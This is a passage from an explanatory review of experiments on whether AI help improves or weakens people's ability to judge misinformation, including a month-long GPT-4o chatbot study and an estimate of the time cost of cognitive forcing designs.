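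A rough calculation suggests that dropout can't explain the whole difference. Of the 321 people in this group, 147 returned, and another 69 would have at the news group's return rate. For the group's average to fall to the news group's 61.4%, those 69 people would have had to get only 28% of the claims right, which is worse than guessing among the three possible answers. The calculation doesn't rule out other differences between the groups. Participants also answered online, and some may have searched the web again, as the first session had encouraged them to do. If so, the exercise gave them a valuable habit of checking claims more than it improved their ability to spot false ones.

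However, asking people to search online to evaluate claims can make them more likely to believe false ones, according to a 2024 study by Aslett and colleagues that Churina and colleagues cite.

### A month of AI help with the news

Rani, Danry and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, followed people for longer. They recruited 105 people, of whom 67 completed three sessions over four weeks and provided valid data. In each session, participants judged whether four news items, each a headline with a picture, were real or fake. They then discussed the same items with a chatbot based on GPT-4o, which tried to persuade them of the right answer, and judged the items again. Finally, they judged new items without the chatbot.

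The chatbot raised accuracy by about 21 percentage points on average. The researchers had removed the items it got wrong in testing, so this gain is what people might get from an AI that is almost always right. But accuracy on the new items at the end of each session was 15.3 points lower in week 4 than in week 0 (p < 0.001). Nearly all of the decline was in recognizing fake items.

The claim that AI help weakens independent judgment rests on this result, but the same study has a better test of lasting skill. Participants also judged items alone at the start of each session, two weeks after they had last used the chatbot. On those items, accuracy was 6.8 points lower in week 4 than in week 0, but the difference was not statistically significant (95% confidence interval from 15.3 points lower to 1.7 points higher). Rani and colleagues think the larger drop may reflect fatigue or short-term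 dependence right after using the chatbot. The study had no group that did the same tasks without AI, so boredom with the study could also explain some of that drop.

The safer conclusion is that a month of conversations with the chatbot taught people nothing measurable about spotting fake news. Many of the 67 participants felt they had learned something, including 18 who had at first doubted that the chatbot could teach them anything.

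The researchers also looked for kinds of conversation that were associated with better judgment. When the chatbot asked guiding questions, people tended to do slightly worse on fake items during the conversation and better on their own afterward. This fits the idea that effort helps later. However, the researchers examined up to 21 kinds of conversation at several points, and the later benefit was barely significant (p = 0.047), so it may be due to chance.

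### What the extra effort costs

The added time is the easiest drawback to estimate. Suppose an AI gives 100 answers, ten of them wrong, and makes the user wait 30 seconds for each, or 50 minutes in total. If the wait works as well as the forcing designs did on average in the meal experiment, the user will follow 48% of the wrong answers instead of 64%, or 1.6 fewer. That is about 31 minutes of waiting for each wrong answer avoided. If the AI is wrong 25% of the time, it is 12.5 minutes. Such a wait might be reasonable for drug doses, but few people would accept it for recipes.

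Users may also reject more correct answers, as they did with Bo's implied answers in the jar experiment. Buçinca and colleagues suggest using forcing only in the small share of cases where it is likely to improve the decision. That would reduce both problems, but the system would need to identify risky answers, and current confidence scores don't do that reliably.

People may also leave for an easier tool. In Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think*, the researcher Riva says that professionals in fields like medicine and law may tolerate tools that demand mental effort, but that consumers usually abandon them. This is Riva's opinion, not a measurement, but some evidence supports it. Some of the copilot's users asked it for the answer, were told to work it out themselves, and never wrote to it again. In the *Althea* study, people who had searched on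 their own rated their second session 3.5 out of 5, while every other session averaged at least 4.4.

None of these experiments let participants switch to an ordinary chatbot, so they can't show how many would. People who switch lose the benefit of the extra effort, and if the new tool is less accurate, they end up worse off than if the first tool had simply answered.

A boost would be easier to justify, because people would make the effort once and keep the benefit. The *Althea* study's sessions took a median of 14 minutes. If a session of searching alone really raised accuracy on new claims by 16 points, and each mistake wasted half an hour, the practice would make up for the time it took after about three claims, provided that people didn't need extra time to judge them. No randomized study has yet shown such a gain in accuracy. A chatbot could offer this practice without imposing it on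 every question. One of the copilot's users asked for something similar, a coach that "sits in the background that you can call on".
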